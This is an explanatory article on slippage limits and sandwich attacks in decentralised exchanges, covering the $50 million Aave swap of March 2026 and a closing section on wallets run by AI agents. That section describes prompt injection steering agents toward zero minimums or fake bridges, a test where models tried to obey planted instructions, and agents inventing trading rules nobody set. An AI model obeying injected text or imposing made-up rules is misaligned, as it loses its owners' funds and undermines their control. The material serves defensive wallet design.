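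Finally, the totals depend on which blockchains a study includes. On Solana, Heimbach and colleagues found 28.0 million attacks in three years, which earned the bots $383 million before fees. That averages $128 million a year, more than twice EigenPhi's figure for losses on Ethereum. On layer-2 networks, where outsiders can't see pending swaps, studies can easily overcount attacks. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the apparent attacks there were false positives and that the median one lost money.

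### Separating attacks from ordinary slippage

*Don't Let MEV Slip*, by Adams, Chan, Markovich and Wan, instead measures the cost to victims by starting from the quotes that Uniswap's interface showed traders between January and August 2023. Three of the four researchers worked at Uniswap Labs, which gave them access to data that outsiders rarely get.

The researchers divide slippage mainly into two parts. Collision slippage comes from ordinary trades that happen to execute first, and adversarial slippage comes from trades that someone placed ahead of the swap to profit from it. To tell them apart, the researchers look at the two transactions directly before the swap. If either one contains a trade and never appeared in the public mempool, they label that trade adversarial. They then simulate the swap again without those trades.

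Suppose the example swap of 10 X is quoted at 9.066 Y. An ordinary trader sells 0.2 X first, which lowers the output to 9.032 Y, so collision slippage is about 0.03 Y. A bot then pushes the output down to the minimum of 8.975 Y, so adversarial slippage is about 0.06 Y.

This method needs mempool data, so the researchers also propose a measure that anyone can calculate from the blockchain. Reordering slippage compares the price a trade got with the average price it would have got if the trades in its block had run in random order:

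reordering slippage = actual price / average price over all orders − 1

In the sandwich attack on the 10 X swap, the block contains the bot's two trades and the victim's. Across the six possible orders, the victim would receive 9.066 Y on average, almost exactly the quote. The victim received 8.975 Y, so the reordering slippage is about 1%. A large reordering slippage doesn't always mean the trader lost money, because the measure also reflects arbitrage trades placed after the swap.

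The study covers two Uniswap v3 pools, one for ether and USDC and one for ether and PEPE, a token that began as a joke and has a much more volatile price. These are the average amounts that traders lost to slippage of all kinds:

| Trade size | Ether–USDC | Ether–PEPE |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.00 | $0.50 (0.14%) |
| $1,000 to $100,000 | $1.00 (0.007%) | $8.30 (0.12%) |
| Over $100,000 | $308.40 (0.11%) | $190.80 (0.14%) |

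In the USDC pool, each additional $1 million of trade size added about 0.14 percentage points of slippage, of which 0.12 were adversarial. Larger trades therefore lost more mainly because bots targeted them. Longer waits increased collision slippage but not adversarial slippage, which suggests bots react almost at once. A PEPE trade was about 80% more likely than a USDC trade to lose over $5 to adversarial slippage.

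### Sending a swap privately

A trader can keep a swap out of the mempool by setting the wallet to send transactions to a private server, which passes them directly to builders. Bots that watch the mempool then can't see the order for 10 X or its minimum of 8.975 Y. The router still checks the minimum and the deadline. The server's operator and the builders can read both, so the trader has to trust them not to use or share this information.

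In 2023 this trust seemed justified. *Don’t Let MEV Slip* examined 8,294 private swaps in the USDC pool and 8,629 in the PEPE pool. Only 3 of the USDC swaps and 12 of the PEPE swaps lost more than $5 to adversarial slippage, and none of these 15 looked like a sandwich attack when checked by hand. The paper also found no conclusive evidence that any of the five largest builders misused its position.

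Sustained sandwich attacks on private swaps began in mid-2024. By June 2026, Heimbach and colleagues had found 30,607 of them on Ethereum, and these attacks earned the bots $622,358 before fees. There were 58 times as many attacks on public swaps in the same three years, even though most swaps were private by the end. Private submission therefore prevents most sandwich attacks, but not all.

Mancino and Rezzoli had reported a much higher rate, with 2,932 attacks on private swaps in two months and losses of $409,237. Their estimate is probably too high, although they call it a lower bound. Researchers treat a swap as private when an archive of the public mempool has no record of it, so public swaps look private whenever the archive misses data. Heimbach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to these gaps. They left out hours with poor data and checked the remaining swaps against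 a second archive.

Many victims switch to private submission. Mancino and Rezzoli followed 36,205 of them and found that 37% had sent a transaction privately within 60 days of their first attack. After a seventh attack, the share was 54%. Some would have switched anyway, since the private share of all Ethereum transactions rose from 32% to 50% between November 2024 and February 2025.

### How private swaps leak

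In the public mempool, a bot usually places its trades directly before and after the victim's. In attacks on private swaps, the bot's trades were a median of 58 transactions before the victim's and 131 after, and nearly half of the attacks spanned more than one block. The bots apparently knew that a swap was coming but couldn't control the order of transactions. Builders are probably not the source of the information, because they can control the order and no builder's blocks contained an unusual share of these attacks.

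Order-flow auctions are a more likely one. Selling 10 X leaves X cheaper in the pool than on other markets, so someone can profit by buying it there right after the swap. This is called back-running, and it doesn't worsen the trader's price. An order-flow auction shows private swaps to searchers, who bid for the right to back-run them, and the trader gets part of the winning bid. The auction rejects bids that would trade ahead of the swap, but a searcher who has seen the swap can still submit an attack through another channel.

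The auctions limit this risk in different ways. MEV-Share lets users choose how much to reveal. MEVBlocker removes the slippage tolerance and mixes in decoy transactions. Blink shows the full transaction, but only to searchers it has approved.

Heimbach and colleagues found that 62.7% of the victims they identified appear in the records of at least one auction, and many appear in several. Sending a swap to two auctions can defeat the protection of both. MEVBlocker publishes each transaction's hash, a kind of fingerprint, without revealing which transactions are decoys. MEV-Share publishes a hash of that hash. A searcher who receives both feeds can hash MEVBlocker's hashes and compare the results with MEV-Share's. Any match must be a genuine swap, and the searcher can then combine what the two auctions reveal about it.

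This doesn't prove that the auctions were the source, because the records are incomplete and the attackers may have had other access. Seven bots carried out all the attacks, and their code and funding suggest that they belong to one operator. At least 62% of the victims' swaps that the researchers could test offered no profitable back-run, so showing them to searchers put the traders at risk with no prospect of a payment. Heimbach and colleagues recommend that auctions not show such swaps to searchers.

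Private swaps can also become public by accident. Sometimes a validator publishes a block too late and the network discards it. Anyone can then read the swaps inside, which are still valid but have not executed. Heimbach and colleagues found 56,730 private swaps in discarded blocks, and bots later attacked 2,875 of them.

Competition explains why bots usually keep so little of their gains. When some of these swaps also reappeared in the public mempool, where many bots could compete for them, bots paid 76% of their gains in fees and the median attack earned one cent. When only bots that read discarded blocks knew about a swap, they paid 11% in fees and the median attack earned $37.

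Solana has no public mempool. Its users' software sends transactions to the validators who will produce the next blocks, yet bots carry out about 20,000 attacks a day. Wise (2026) reports in *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* that, according to an investigation by Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs, validators sell early access to the trades they receive, at prices from about $1,000 a month. Trading apps on Solana can mark a transaction as protected from front-running, but the mark applies to only one of the routes to a validator. The app Axiom had marked 98.5% of the 21.5 million transactions in which its users were attacked.

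A bot may not need leaked orders to sandwich a trader. On the layer-2 network Base, three wallets sold a similar amount of ether about every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot placed its trades in the neighbouring blocks, apparently without seeing any of these swaps in advance. Private submission can't protect a trader whose next order is this predictable.

### Signed orders on CoW Swap

Another approach is to let somebody else execute the trade. The user signs an order, which is a message and not a transaction, and third parties compete to fill it. CoW Swap calls these parties solvers. For the example trade, the process works as follows:

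1. The user signs an order to sell 10 X for at least 8.975 Y before a stated expiry time. A token allowance lets CoW Swap's contracts take the 10 X.
2. CoW Swap puts the order in a batch with other users' orders and sends the batch to the solvers.
3. Each solver proposes a way to fill the batch, using exchange pools, its own tokens or other orders in the batch. The solver that offers users the best result wins.
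4. The winner submits the transaction and pays the network fee. The contract checks the signature, the expiry and the minimum, and reverts if any check fails.

If nobody fills the order in time, it expires and the user pays no network fee. According to CoW DAO's *What is a sandwich attack and how can you protect yourself?*, the solver, not the user, takes the loss if a bot sandwiches the transaction. But the user has signed only a minimum price, so getting a better one depends on the auction.

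Suppose a user's minimum is 8.98 Y, and one solver can deliver 9.06 Y while another can deliver 9.10 Y. The better solver has to offer at least 9.06 Y to win, so the user gets most of the difference between the minimum and the market price. Without a competitor, the better solver could offer 8.98 Y and keep 0.12 Y. The amount the user receives therefore depends mostly on the second-best solver.

All orders in a batch that trade the same two tokens get the same price, so nobody gains from reordering trades within the batch. Solvers can also match users with each other. If another user wants to sell 9.5 Y for X, the two can trade directly at 0.95 Y per X. The first user gets 9.5 Y instead of the pool's 9.066 Y, and the second gets 10 X instead of 8.65 X. *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (Yuminaga, Chen and Sui, 2025) cites a study that found the number of such matches negligible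 in practice. Most trades on CoW Swap still go through pools, where a bot could attack the whole batch.

### Declining prices on UniswapX

UniswapX first collects non-binding quotes from third parties, which it calls fillers. The user then signs an order with a minimum and an expiry. UniswapX asks the fillers for firm quotes, and the one with the best quote gets to execute the order through the Reactor contract.

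The order can also use a Dutch auction, in which the price declines over time. Suppose the amount a filler must pay for the user's 10 X starts at 9.10 Y and falls evenly to 8.975 Y over 60 seconds. A filler who can obtain 9.06 Y for the 10 X, after costs, would lose money by filling the order immediately. On Ethereum, which has a block every 12 seconds, the filler can first profit after 24 seconds, when the required amount is 9.05 Y. A filler with competitors will fill the order then, because waiting another 12 seconds risks losing it, but one without competitors can wait the full minute, pay 8.975 Y and keep 0.085 Y.

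*RediSwap* (2024) argues that UniswapX gives fillers a reason to pay only the limit price, whereas solvers on CoW Swap have to offer the best result to win. The example suggests that this is true of UniswapX mainly when competition is weak, as it often has been. Between August 2023 and February 2025, two firms filled more than 90% of UniswapX's volume, according to Yuminaga and colleagues. On CoW Swap, the largest solver had 25% and the next five had about 10% each. *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (2024) warned that weak competition on UniswapX could be costing its users money.

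### What users of signed orders received

Yuminaga and colleagues compared signed orders filled from August 2023 to February 2024 with what the same trades would have returned in the largest Uniswap v2 and v3 pools, after network fees. For trades between ether and USDC, signed orders consistently beat the v2 pool, by more than 1% on trades above 100 ether. Only CoW Swap consistently beat the v3 pool, by at least 0.2% on its largest trades, compared with 0 to 0.1% on UniswapX. For PEPE, which had most of its pooled tokens in v2, signed orders did far better than the v3 pool but about the same as the v2 pool on most trades.

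The comparison assumes that the pool trade would run first in its block, ahead of any bot, so it leaves out the losses from sandwich attacks that signed orders are meant to prevent. Other choices favour signed orders. The comparison sets each trade against a single pool, although ordinary routers can split a trade across several. It also excludes unfilled orders and price changes while users wait for a batch. CoW Swap was giving its solvers 16 million COW tokens a year, which helped them offer better prices.

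### Who can use the gap

Sandwich bots in the public mempool compete by paying the builder, so more competition lowers their profits, but the victim still receives only the minimum set by the slippage limit. Solvers and fillers compete by paying the user, so the user benefits when more of them compete.

| Method | Who sees the minimum | Who can use the gap above it | If nobody competes |
|---|---|---|---|
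| Public mempool | Everyone | Any bot, which pays most of it to the builder | A single bot keeps more, and the trader still gets the minimum |
| Private submission | The server's operator and the builders | Either of them, or anyone who gets the information | The swap gets the pool's price |
| Order-flow auction | The operator, the builders and, in some auctions, searchers | A searcher who misuses the information | The swap gets the pool's price, with no payment for a back-run |
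| CoW Swap | CoW Swap and its solvers | The winning solver | The only solver can pay little more than the minimum |
| UniswapX | UniswapX and its fillers | The filler | The price can fall to the minimum |

A trader who uses a signed order therefore still needs a tight minimum, because the minimum is the only protection left when competition fails. A very low minimum protects almost nothing, as in the March 2026 Aave trade described in the next section.

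## When does a minimum output fail to protect the trader?

Interfaces usually set the minimum output a small percentage below the quote, so a minimum based on a poor quote does little to protect the trader. On 12 March 2026, a trader exchanged $50.4 million of USDT, a dollar-backed token, for about $36,000 worth of AAVE. The order had a minimum output and a slippage tolerance of 1.21%, and the trade stayed within both.

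### A large order in a tiny pool

Aave is a lending service on Ethereum, and AAVE is its token. The trader had USDT deposited there and wanted to exchange it for an AAVE deposit. Aave's website passes such exchanges to CoW Swap, where solvers compete to fill signed orders. The order was fill-or-kill, meaning a solver had to fill it all at once or not at all.

Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* traces the route. The solver withdrew the USDT from Aave and bought 17,957 WETH (ether in token form) with it on Uniswap v3. It then sold all the WETH into a SushiSwap pool that held only 17.65 WETH and 331.63 AAVE. With a 0.3% fee, the usual formula gives the pool's output:

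331.63 × 0.997 × 17,957 / (17.65 + 0.997 × 17,957) = 331.30 AAVE

The order took all but a third of one AAVE token from the pool. The trader received 327.24 of the 331.30 AAVE. A pool of this kind never runs out completely, so no order is too large for it to fill.

Whale Alert's *Trader swaps $50M on Aave but receives just 324 AAVE* (2026) estimates that the trader lost about $13.6 million on the Uniswap purchase, although Rekt describes that purchase as normally priced. The SushiSwap pool's figures support Whale Alert's estimate. The pool was worth about $73,000, half of it in WETH, so one WETH was worth about $2,070. The trader paid about $2,800 for each, losing roughly $13.3 million before the order reached the SushiSwap pool.

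The swap left that pool with nearly 18,000 WETH and almost no AAVE, so anyone with AAVE could sell it there at far above the market price. In the next transaction, a bot took out 17,929 WETH. By the formula, it needed to sell only about 129 AAVE, worth some $14,000, to do so. The bot paid 13,087 ether of its gain to Titan, the builder of the block.

Some press reports called this a sandwich attack. Rekt calls it a back-run, because nobody had used the SushiSwap pool in that block before the trader's swap. The trader also received almost exactly the quoted amount, which fits Rekt's account.

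### How the minimum came to be 325 AAVE

Three solvers offered quotes before the trader signed, according to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026). The best ones would have returned AAVE worth $5 million to $6 million. But CoW Swap tests quotes before using them, and its test rejected every route that needed more than 12 million units of gas, a fixed limit left over from older code. Only one quote passed, for about 329 AAVE. The signed minimum was 1.21% below it:

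328.9 × (1 − 0.0121) = 324.9 AAVE

| | Amount of AAVE | Value at $110 each |
|---|---|---|
| $50.4 million at the market price | about 458,000 | $50.4 million |
| Best rejected quotes | about 45,000 to 55,000 | $5 million to $6 million |
| Accepted quote | 328.9 | $36,200 |
| Signed minimum | 324.94 | $35,700 |
| Received | 327.24 | $36,000 |

Aave engineer Martin Grabina (2026) pointed out that the trader received a surplus of 0.7% over the signed minimum, but the trader still got 0.5% less than the quote. That quote was almost certainly 329 AAVE, the figure CoW Swap gives. Grabina's figure of fewer than 140 AAVE can't be right, because a slippage tolerance sets the minimum below the quote, and the signed minimum was 324.94 AAVE.

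The minimum was 4 AAVE, or about $440, below the quote. That was the most the trader could lose to price changes after the quote, so the limit worked as designed. The quote already reflected the other $50 million loss. A tolerance of 0.1% would have raised the minimum to 328.6 AAVE, more than the 327.24 AAVE the trader received. But a solver could still have met that minimum from the pool's 331.30 AAVE, and the trader would have gained only about $150.

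### The auction after the signature

The solvers' auction normally improves on the minimum. A solver that CoW Swap calls Solver E found a much better route and won two auctions in a row, but it submitted neither transaction and then stopped bidding. Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster* reports that Solver B, whose bids had worsened from one auction to the next, won the third by default. CoW Swap had no way to detect a winner that repeatedly failed to deliver.

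The same failures might have been harmless with a higher minimum. Suppose a quote of 50,000 AAVE, worth $5.5 million, had passed the test. At the same tolerance, the minimum would have been about 49,400 AAVE, and the contract would have rejected Solver B's 327 AAVE. If nobody had met the minimum, the order would have expired and the trader would have kept the $50.4 million.

This would have worked even if no solver could have delivered the 50,000 AAVE, and quite possibly none could. The best route needed about 20 million units of gas, but Ethereum has limited each transaction to about 16.8 million since an upgrade in December 2025, so an up-to-date gas ceiling would have rejected that route too. Solver E's two wins left no trace on the blockchain, which is consistent with transactions above the network's limit, since those can't enter a block. CoW Swap had not yet explained Solver E's failure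 when it published its account.

### Two post-mortems

Aave and CoW Swap each published an analysis two days after the trade. Aave blamed "the routing of a large trade through a market with poor liquidity" (quoted by yyctrader in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*). Aave's interface had shown the warning "High price impact (99.9%)" and required the user to tick a box accepting a possible loss of 100%. The user ticked it on a phone, according to Aave's internal log. On the day of the trade, Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov (2026), had promised to return about $600,000 in fees. Aave later corrected the figure to $110,368.

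CoW Swap described a chain of failures: the outdated gas ceiling, the solver that didn't deliver, and a possible leak. The solver had sent its transaction through a private channel, but Etherscan, a website for looking up transactions, gave it a label that normally appears only if a transaction was in the public mempool before it entered a block.

Aave's account correctly explains most of the loss. Even the best quotes implied a loss of about 90%, so no solver could have made this a good trade, and better routing would have recovered at most $6 million. CoW Swap's account, unlike Aave's, explains why the order's minimum was low enough for the worst route to satisfy it. The leak may have helped bots prepare, but it matters least because they traded after the swap, when the trader had already taken the full loss.

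CoW DAO, the organisation behind CoW Swap, first responded that the trade followed the parameters of the signed order, AMBCrypto reported. The trade did follow them, but a contract can only enforce the number in a bounded approval. It cannot detect that 325 AAVE is an absurdly small amount for $50 million. Rekt cites an online poll in which 44% of 657 voters blamed the interface, 41% the user and 15% the protocol.

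### Did the screen show a better quote?

One critic disputes that the trader saw the bad quote. According to a summary in Flashbots' weekly reading list, *The MEV Letter*, Ehsan's article *The $50M UI Lie* argues that Aave's interface showed an optimistic quote and then posted a materially different order, which let a solver use the tiny pool although better liquidity was available.

Grabina's post contradicts the claim, though it is not a reply to Ehsan. Grabina wrote that the order's public record includes the original rate presented to the user, that Aave had checked the interactions against its internal analytics, and that anyone could reproduce them because the code is open.

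The public record proves which minimum the trader signed, but not what appeared on the phone, for which the main evidence is Aave's own log. Aave's version still seems more likely, because a good quote and a 99.9% price-impact warning on the same screen would have contradicted each other.

If Ehsan is right, the trader agreed to one quote but signed a minimum based on another. That would be a different kind of failure, and no slippage tolerance protects against it. The trader's best defence would be a wallet that reads the minimum from the order itself and displays it in ordinary units next to the amount being sold.

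### From a warning to a block

Aave responded with Aave Shield, which by default blocks any swap with a price impact above 25%. Users who want to go ahead have to turn it off in the settings, which takes more deliberate effort than ticking a checkbox before confirming. The default setting would have stopped the March trade.

Aave's previous interface apparently had a similar safeguard. Marc Zeller, who founded a group that long worked on Aave's governance, wrote that it had a hard limit of about 30%. Aave replaced that interface's swap feature with the CoW Swap version in December 2025 and did not keep the limit. Rekt also reports that LlamaSwap, a free tool that compares exchanges, refused the same trade when its founder tried it.

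A 25% limit is still generous for a large order. It allows a loss of $12.6 million on $50.4 million, but may block a $100 purchase of an obscure token over a $26 loss. A limit in dollars would handle both orders more sensibly. DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* similarly argues that a warning given as a percentage is easier to overlook than a sentence stating that the user will receive about $35,000 for $50 million. It also quotes a designer, James Dawson, who wants more than a checkbox whenever someone is about to lose over $100,000.

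CoW Swap objected that hard blocks take away choice, which matters in a market crash or when a dollar-backed token loses its peg. Someone who holds a collapsing token may reasonably accept 40% below its last normal price. But that person can also take half a minute to change a setting, so the argument supports an override in the settings more than a checkbox. Cosmos' *Safe Swapping*, a guide for developers of swap applications, is stricter and advises them to make transactions fail if they trigger a warning.

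Aave Shield works in Aave's interface and doesn't change the order that CoW Swap's contract receives, which still has a minimum and an expiry. Somebody who submits an order through another application therefore doesn't get the protection.

### A similar result in July

In July 2026, another trader sold about $2 million of ether and received tokens worth about $14,500. Because the swap executed, any minimum on the final output was worth at most that much, about 0.7% of the amount sold. A 1% tolerance on a fair quote would have set the minimum near $1.98 million.

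Two mistakes could have produced this result. The trader may have accepted a terrible quote with an ordinary tolerance, as in March, or a good quote with a tolerance of more than 99%. A tighter tolerance would have prevented the loss only in the second case.

### No minimum at all

Some programs set the minimum to zero, often because a failed swap would interrupt something else. ZetaChain, a blockchain that moves assets between other blockchains, did this when it swapped users' tokens to pay network fees. Zellic's audit finding *No slippage limit set in Uniswap swap* shows the call to the v2 function `swapExactTokensForTokens`. The minimum is zero and the deadline is 10^17, a Unix timestamp about three billion years away, so neither limit could ever stop a swap.

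Zellic recommended letting users specify a minimum. ZetaChain agreed that users might overpay, but declined. When a transfer between blockchains fails, ZetaChain must pay a transaction fee to send the funds back. If the swap for that fee also failed, ZetaChain would instead refund the user on ZetaChain itself, and the user would need another transaction to return the money to the original blockchain. The team considered this worse than some slippage. It kept the recommendation on its list for later and planned to monitor pool liquidity.

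This is a defensible choice for small fees in large pools. A bot can't profit from sandwiching a swap smaller than about 0.3% of the pool's reserve, whatever the minimum, so it makes sense to monitor the pool's size. But only the reserve at execution matters. Suppose a liquidity provider owns 99.9% of the example pool of 100 X and 100 Y and withdraws its share just before somebody sells 0.1 X. The output drops from 0.0996 Y to 0.0499 Y, and with a minimum of zero the swap still goes through.

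A minimum of zero is rarely the best choice, even for someone who badly wants the transaction to succeed, because a loose minimum would still limit the loss. If ZetaChain had set the minimum at half the expected output, the swap would almost never have failed in ordinary trading, and a user could not have lost more than half of it.

Deposits into a pool need minimums too. Flashbots lists a case that EigenPhi analysed, in which a user lost $851,000 by adding liquidity to a Uniswap v2 pool without slippage protection. The attack uses the rule that a deposit has to match the current ratio of the reserves. Leave fees aside, and suppose someone offers up to 100 X and 100 Y to the example pool:

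1. A bot sells 100 X for 50 Y, which leaves 200 X and 50 Y in the pool.
2. The deposit now has to be in the ratio of four to one, so the router takes 100 X and only 25 Y.
3. The bot sells its 50 Y for 120 X, a profit of 20 X.

Once arbitrage has brought the pool back to one X per Y, the depositor's third of the pool is worth 100 Y, but the tokens they put in were worth 125 Y. The v2 router accepts a minimum for each token in a deposit. A minimum of 99 Y would have made this deposit revert, because the router took only 25 Y.

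### A minimum that moves with the price

Contracts that invest other people's money often swap tokens automatically, with nobody present to supply a minimum. A developer may have the contract get a quote from the router and subtract 1%, in the same transaction as the swap. The resulting minimum is never zero, but it gives no protection because the quote comes from the same reserves as the swap. The swap therefore always meets the minimum, just as a deadline of `block.timestamp` never expires.

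Suppose such a contract is about to sell 10 X in the example pool. A bot sells 100 X first:

| | Minimum signed in advance | Minimum computed in the transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Quote used | 9.066 Y | 2.378 Y |
| Minimum | 8.975 Y | 2.354 Y |
| Output after the bot's sale | 2.378 Y | 2.378 Y |
| Result | Reverts | Executes |

After the swap in the right-hand column, the bot sells its 49.9 Y back for 107.2 X. It gains 7.2 X, about 68 times the 0.106 X it could take from a trader who had signed a minimum of 8.975 Y.

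The attack is easier still if the contract lets anyone trigger the swap. The attacker can then write a program that sells the 100 X, triggers the contract and buys back the X in a single transaction, which removes the risk of the trades happening in the wrong order. The attacker doesn't need to own 100 X, because some services on Ethereum offer flash loans, which require no collateral but which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the attack wouldn't be profitable, the program can revert the whole transaction, and the attacker loses only the network fee.

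The remedy is to take the minimum, or the price behind it, from somewhere that the attacker's trade can't reach.

### An independent reference price

A reference price gives the trader a second minimum that doesn't depend on the quote:

reference minimum = amount sold × reference price × (1 − margin)

If the reference minimum is above the quote, the trader should not sign. Otherwise the trader signs the higher of the two minimums. The next table applies this to a sale of 10 X when other markets price X at 1 Y. The tolerance is 1% and the margin is 12%, which leaves room for the ordinary price impact in the example pool. The second column compares each quote with the pool's own marginal price:

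| Pool at the time of the quote | Quote below the pool's own price by | Quote | 1% below the quote | Reference minimum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 X and 100 Y | 9.3% | 9.066 Y | 8.975 Y | 8.80 Y | Sign 8.975 Y |
| 10 X and 10 Y | 50% | 4.992 Y | 4.943 Y | 8.80 Y | Refuse |
| 200 X and 50 Y, after a sale of 100 X | 5.0% | 2.378 Y | 2.354 Y | 8.80 Y | Refuse |

The pool of 10 X and 10 Y resembles the March trade, in which the pool was correctly priced but too small for the order. Before the swap, the price of AAVE in the SushiSwap pool was about $110, the same as in the rest of the market. Comparing the quote with the pools' own prices was therefore enough to reveal the problem, which Aave's warning flagged.

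The manipulated pool is harder to recognize because the quote looks better against the pool's own distorted price than the undisturbed pool's quote did against its price. A 25% block based on that measure would let the swap pass. The trader would lose three quarters of the value, but this can be detected only by comparing the quote with a price from outside the pool.

A reference price can't replace the quote, however. Its margin has to cover the pool's fee, the price impact and small differences between markets, which makes it too wide to deter bots. If the trader in the undisturbed pool signed a minimum output of 8.80 Y, a sandwich attack could take 2.9% of the output. The margin below the quote can be much tighter because it only has to cover changes in one pool over a short time.

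For a person, the price on a large exchange is usually a good enough reference. A contract can't look that up without an oracle, a service that writes outside prices to the blockchain. A contract can also compute an average of a Uniswap v2 pool's past prices, as Adams and colleagues describe in the v2 white paper. Each pool keeps a running total of its price at the start of each block, multiplied by the seconds since the last update. To get the average, a contract reads this total at two times and divides the difference by the seconds between them.

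Trades that begin and end within one block don't affect this average, which rules out the ordinary sandwich attack. If someone sells 100 X and leaves the price at 0.25 Y for one 12-second block, the 30-minute average falls only from 1 Y to 0.995 Y. But the average reacts just as slowly to real news. Five minutes after a genuine fall of 10%, the average has dropped by only 1.7%, so a contract with a narrow margin would reject a fair trade.

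Outside prices can also be wrong. Two days before the $50 million swap, a configuration error in one of Aave's own oracles undervalued a form of staked ether by about 2.85%. Aave sells a borrower's collateral when its recorded value falls too far, so the error caused roughly $26 million in unjustified sales across 34 accounts. The same error in a check on a swap would have done far less harm, because it would have lowered the reference minimum from 8.80 Y to 8.55 Y and the trader would still have signed a minimum of 8.975 Y.

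## How can a wallet controlled by an AI agent enforce such limits?

An AI agent that controls a wallet usually writes the whole transaction, including the minimum output and the deadline. The agent also reads emails, web pages, token names and the output of quoting tools, and an attacker can hide instructions in any of them (prompt injection). A misled agent may set the minimum output to zero, which the router accepts, just as it does when a contract's developer has chosen zero.

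*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, was published in January and says that agents should treat the minimum output as a security parameter, not just a convenience setting. Agents are attractive targets because they repeat similar trades quickly and often predictably. But a minimum can't protect the owner from a misled agent if the agent chooses it.

Capable agents resist many of these attacks. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) ran 20 test episodes in which two Claude models operated a wallet, and 12 of the episodes included planted instructions. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange pool, but both tried to send money to a fake bridge (a service that moves assets between blockchains) because the request looked identical to one for a real bridge. The smaller model also reported trying to follow two other planted instructions, which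 a safety filter blocked. Both models knew they were working on a test network, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The owner therefore needs limits that the agent can't change. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing hard limits, such as spending caps, approved counterparties and time windows, as close to the wallet as possible. Questions that need interpretation, such as whether a permitted counterparty is also suitable, would mostly be decided outside the blockchain.

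### What agent wallets let the owner fix

Several companies offer wallets for AI agents, and the limits they advertise are mainly on spending. Circle, which issues USDC, lets the owner cap how much USDC and EURC (its euro-backed token) the agent moves per transaction, day, week and month. The owner can also restrict the agent to listed addresses. Circle confirms each change to these settings with a code sent by email, which helps only if the agent can't read that mailbox.

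MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a cap on the total value that can leave the wallet in 24 hours. The owner must approve anything above the cap through a second device or app. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* lists caps per session and per transaction. Cobo fixes the agent's spending limits once the owner's agreement with the agent takes effect.

A spending cap limits what the agent can lose only by limiting how much it can trade. To risk no more than $50, an owner has to set the cap at $50, whereas a minimum output 1% below a fair quote limits the loss to $50 on a $5,000 trade. MetaMask's cap also counts every swap in full, so exchanging $10 of USDC for ether and then the ether for another token uses up $20. Frequent trading therefore requires a high cap, and a single swap with a minimum output of zero could lose the full capped amount. Circle's guide to its spending policies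 doesn't mention a setting for the minimum output.

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which software outside the model limits slippage. For 21 days, 3,505 AI agents traded their users' ether for 12 tokens on the layer-2 network Base. The software checked every proposed trade against a maximum trade size and a slippage tolerance, which could be anything from 0.10% to 50%. The agents' account could submit swaps but couldn't withdraw funds or change the settings.

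The tests before launch showed why limits written into an agent's instructions are not enough. Agents cited rules that nobody had given them in 57% of their decisions to sell, and they treated suggested numbers as targets. Better wording reduced the invented rules to 3%, but even that rate makes instructions an unreliable way to enforce a limit on losses.

The agents in this experiment could only buy, sell or wait, and they traded in a few known pools. An agent with a general-purpose wallet can also pay invoices, grant token allowances and hand over control of contracts, and a slippage tolerance does not limit any of these actions.

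### Proof-Gated Signing, step by step

Ghosh, an independent researcher, published a design in September 2026 that covers most of what such a wallet can do. It starts from a weakness in the usual checks, which all happen before the wallet signs a transaction. The wallet may compare the transaction with an allowlist (a list of permitted contracts and recipients), have a second AI model review it, or simulate it. By the time the transaction executes, somebody may have traded in the pool, replaced the code of an upgradeable contract, or raised a token's transfer fee.

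Ghosh calls this state drift, meaning any change in the relevant state between the check and execution. The price changes that cause slippage are the most familiar kind.

In Proof-Gated Signing, a separate program called the guard holds the signing key, and the agent can only send it proposals. The guard and the wallet then proceed as follows:

1. The guard simulates the transaction on a copy of the blockchain. It records how the wallet's balances would change, who would receive money, which allowances would remain and who would own the wallet's contracts.
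2. It refuses the proposal if money would go to a personal account that isn't on the owner's list, if an untrusted contract would keep an allowance, or if a contract would change owner. It also refuses if tokens without a known price would enter or leave the wallet.
3. It tests the owner's loss limits at every price within 0.5% of a reference price. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas, looks for a price at which the loss would be too large. If it finds one, the guard refuses and gives the agent that example.
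4. The guard derives post-conditions from the simulation. The wallet may not pay out more than it did there, and it must receive at least 99% of what it received there. The solver then checks that every result within these conditions also respects the loss limits. If some don't, the guard tries again with 100% in place of 99%, and refuses if that fails too.
5. The wallet, which is itself a smart contract, runs the transaction and tests the post-conditions before it ends. If one fails, everything reverts.

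The owner's policy has two limits on losses:

loss ≤ 3% × value sent out + $25

loss + earlier losses in the session ≤ $5,000

The loss is the value sent out minus the value received. Payments to approved payees don't count as value sent out. The first limit leaves room for ordinary fees and price impact, and the second caps the total loss from a series of individually acceptable transactions.

Suppose that X and Y are each worth $1,000, and the agent proposes to sell 10 X in the pool of 10,000 X and 10,000 Y with a minimum of zero. The simulation returns 9.960 Y, so the wallet must receive at least 99% of that, or 9.860 Y. The worst case within the price range is that X is really worth $1,005 and Y only $995:

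| Result | Y received | Worst-case loss | Loss allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 9.960 Y | $140 | $326.50 |
| Lowest the post-conditions accept | 9.860 Y | $239 | $326.50 |

Both losses are within the limit, so the guard signs. If a bot then pushes the output below 9.860 Y, the wallet reverts the swap, even though the agent's own minimum was zero.

The guard would refuse the same sale in the pool of 100 X and 100 Y, because the output of 9.066 Y means a loss of more than $900, nearly three times the limit. The policy therefore also serves as the independent reference price discussed earlier. It would have rejected the exchange of $50.4 million for $36,000 worth of AAVE if the guard had checked it, but that trade was a signed order, and the guard checks transactions, not messages signed outside the blockchain. MetaMask's outflow cap doesn't count such signatures either.

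Ghosh acknowledges that this policy doesn't strictly need a solver. The worst case is always at one end of each price range, so a short calculation like the one above would be enough. A solver becomes useful when an owner adds rules that connect several assets, such as a minimum total holding of dollar-backed tokens.

### What the guarantee depends on

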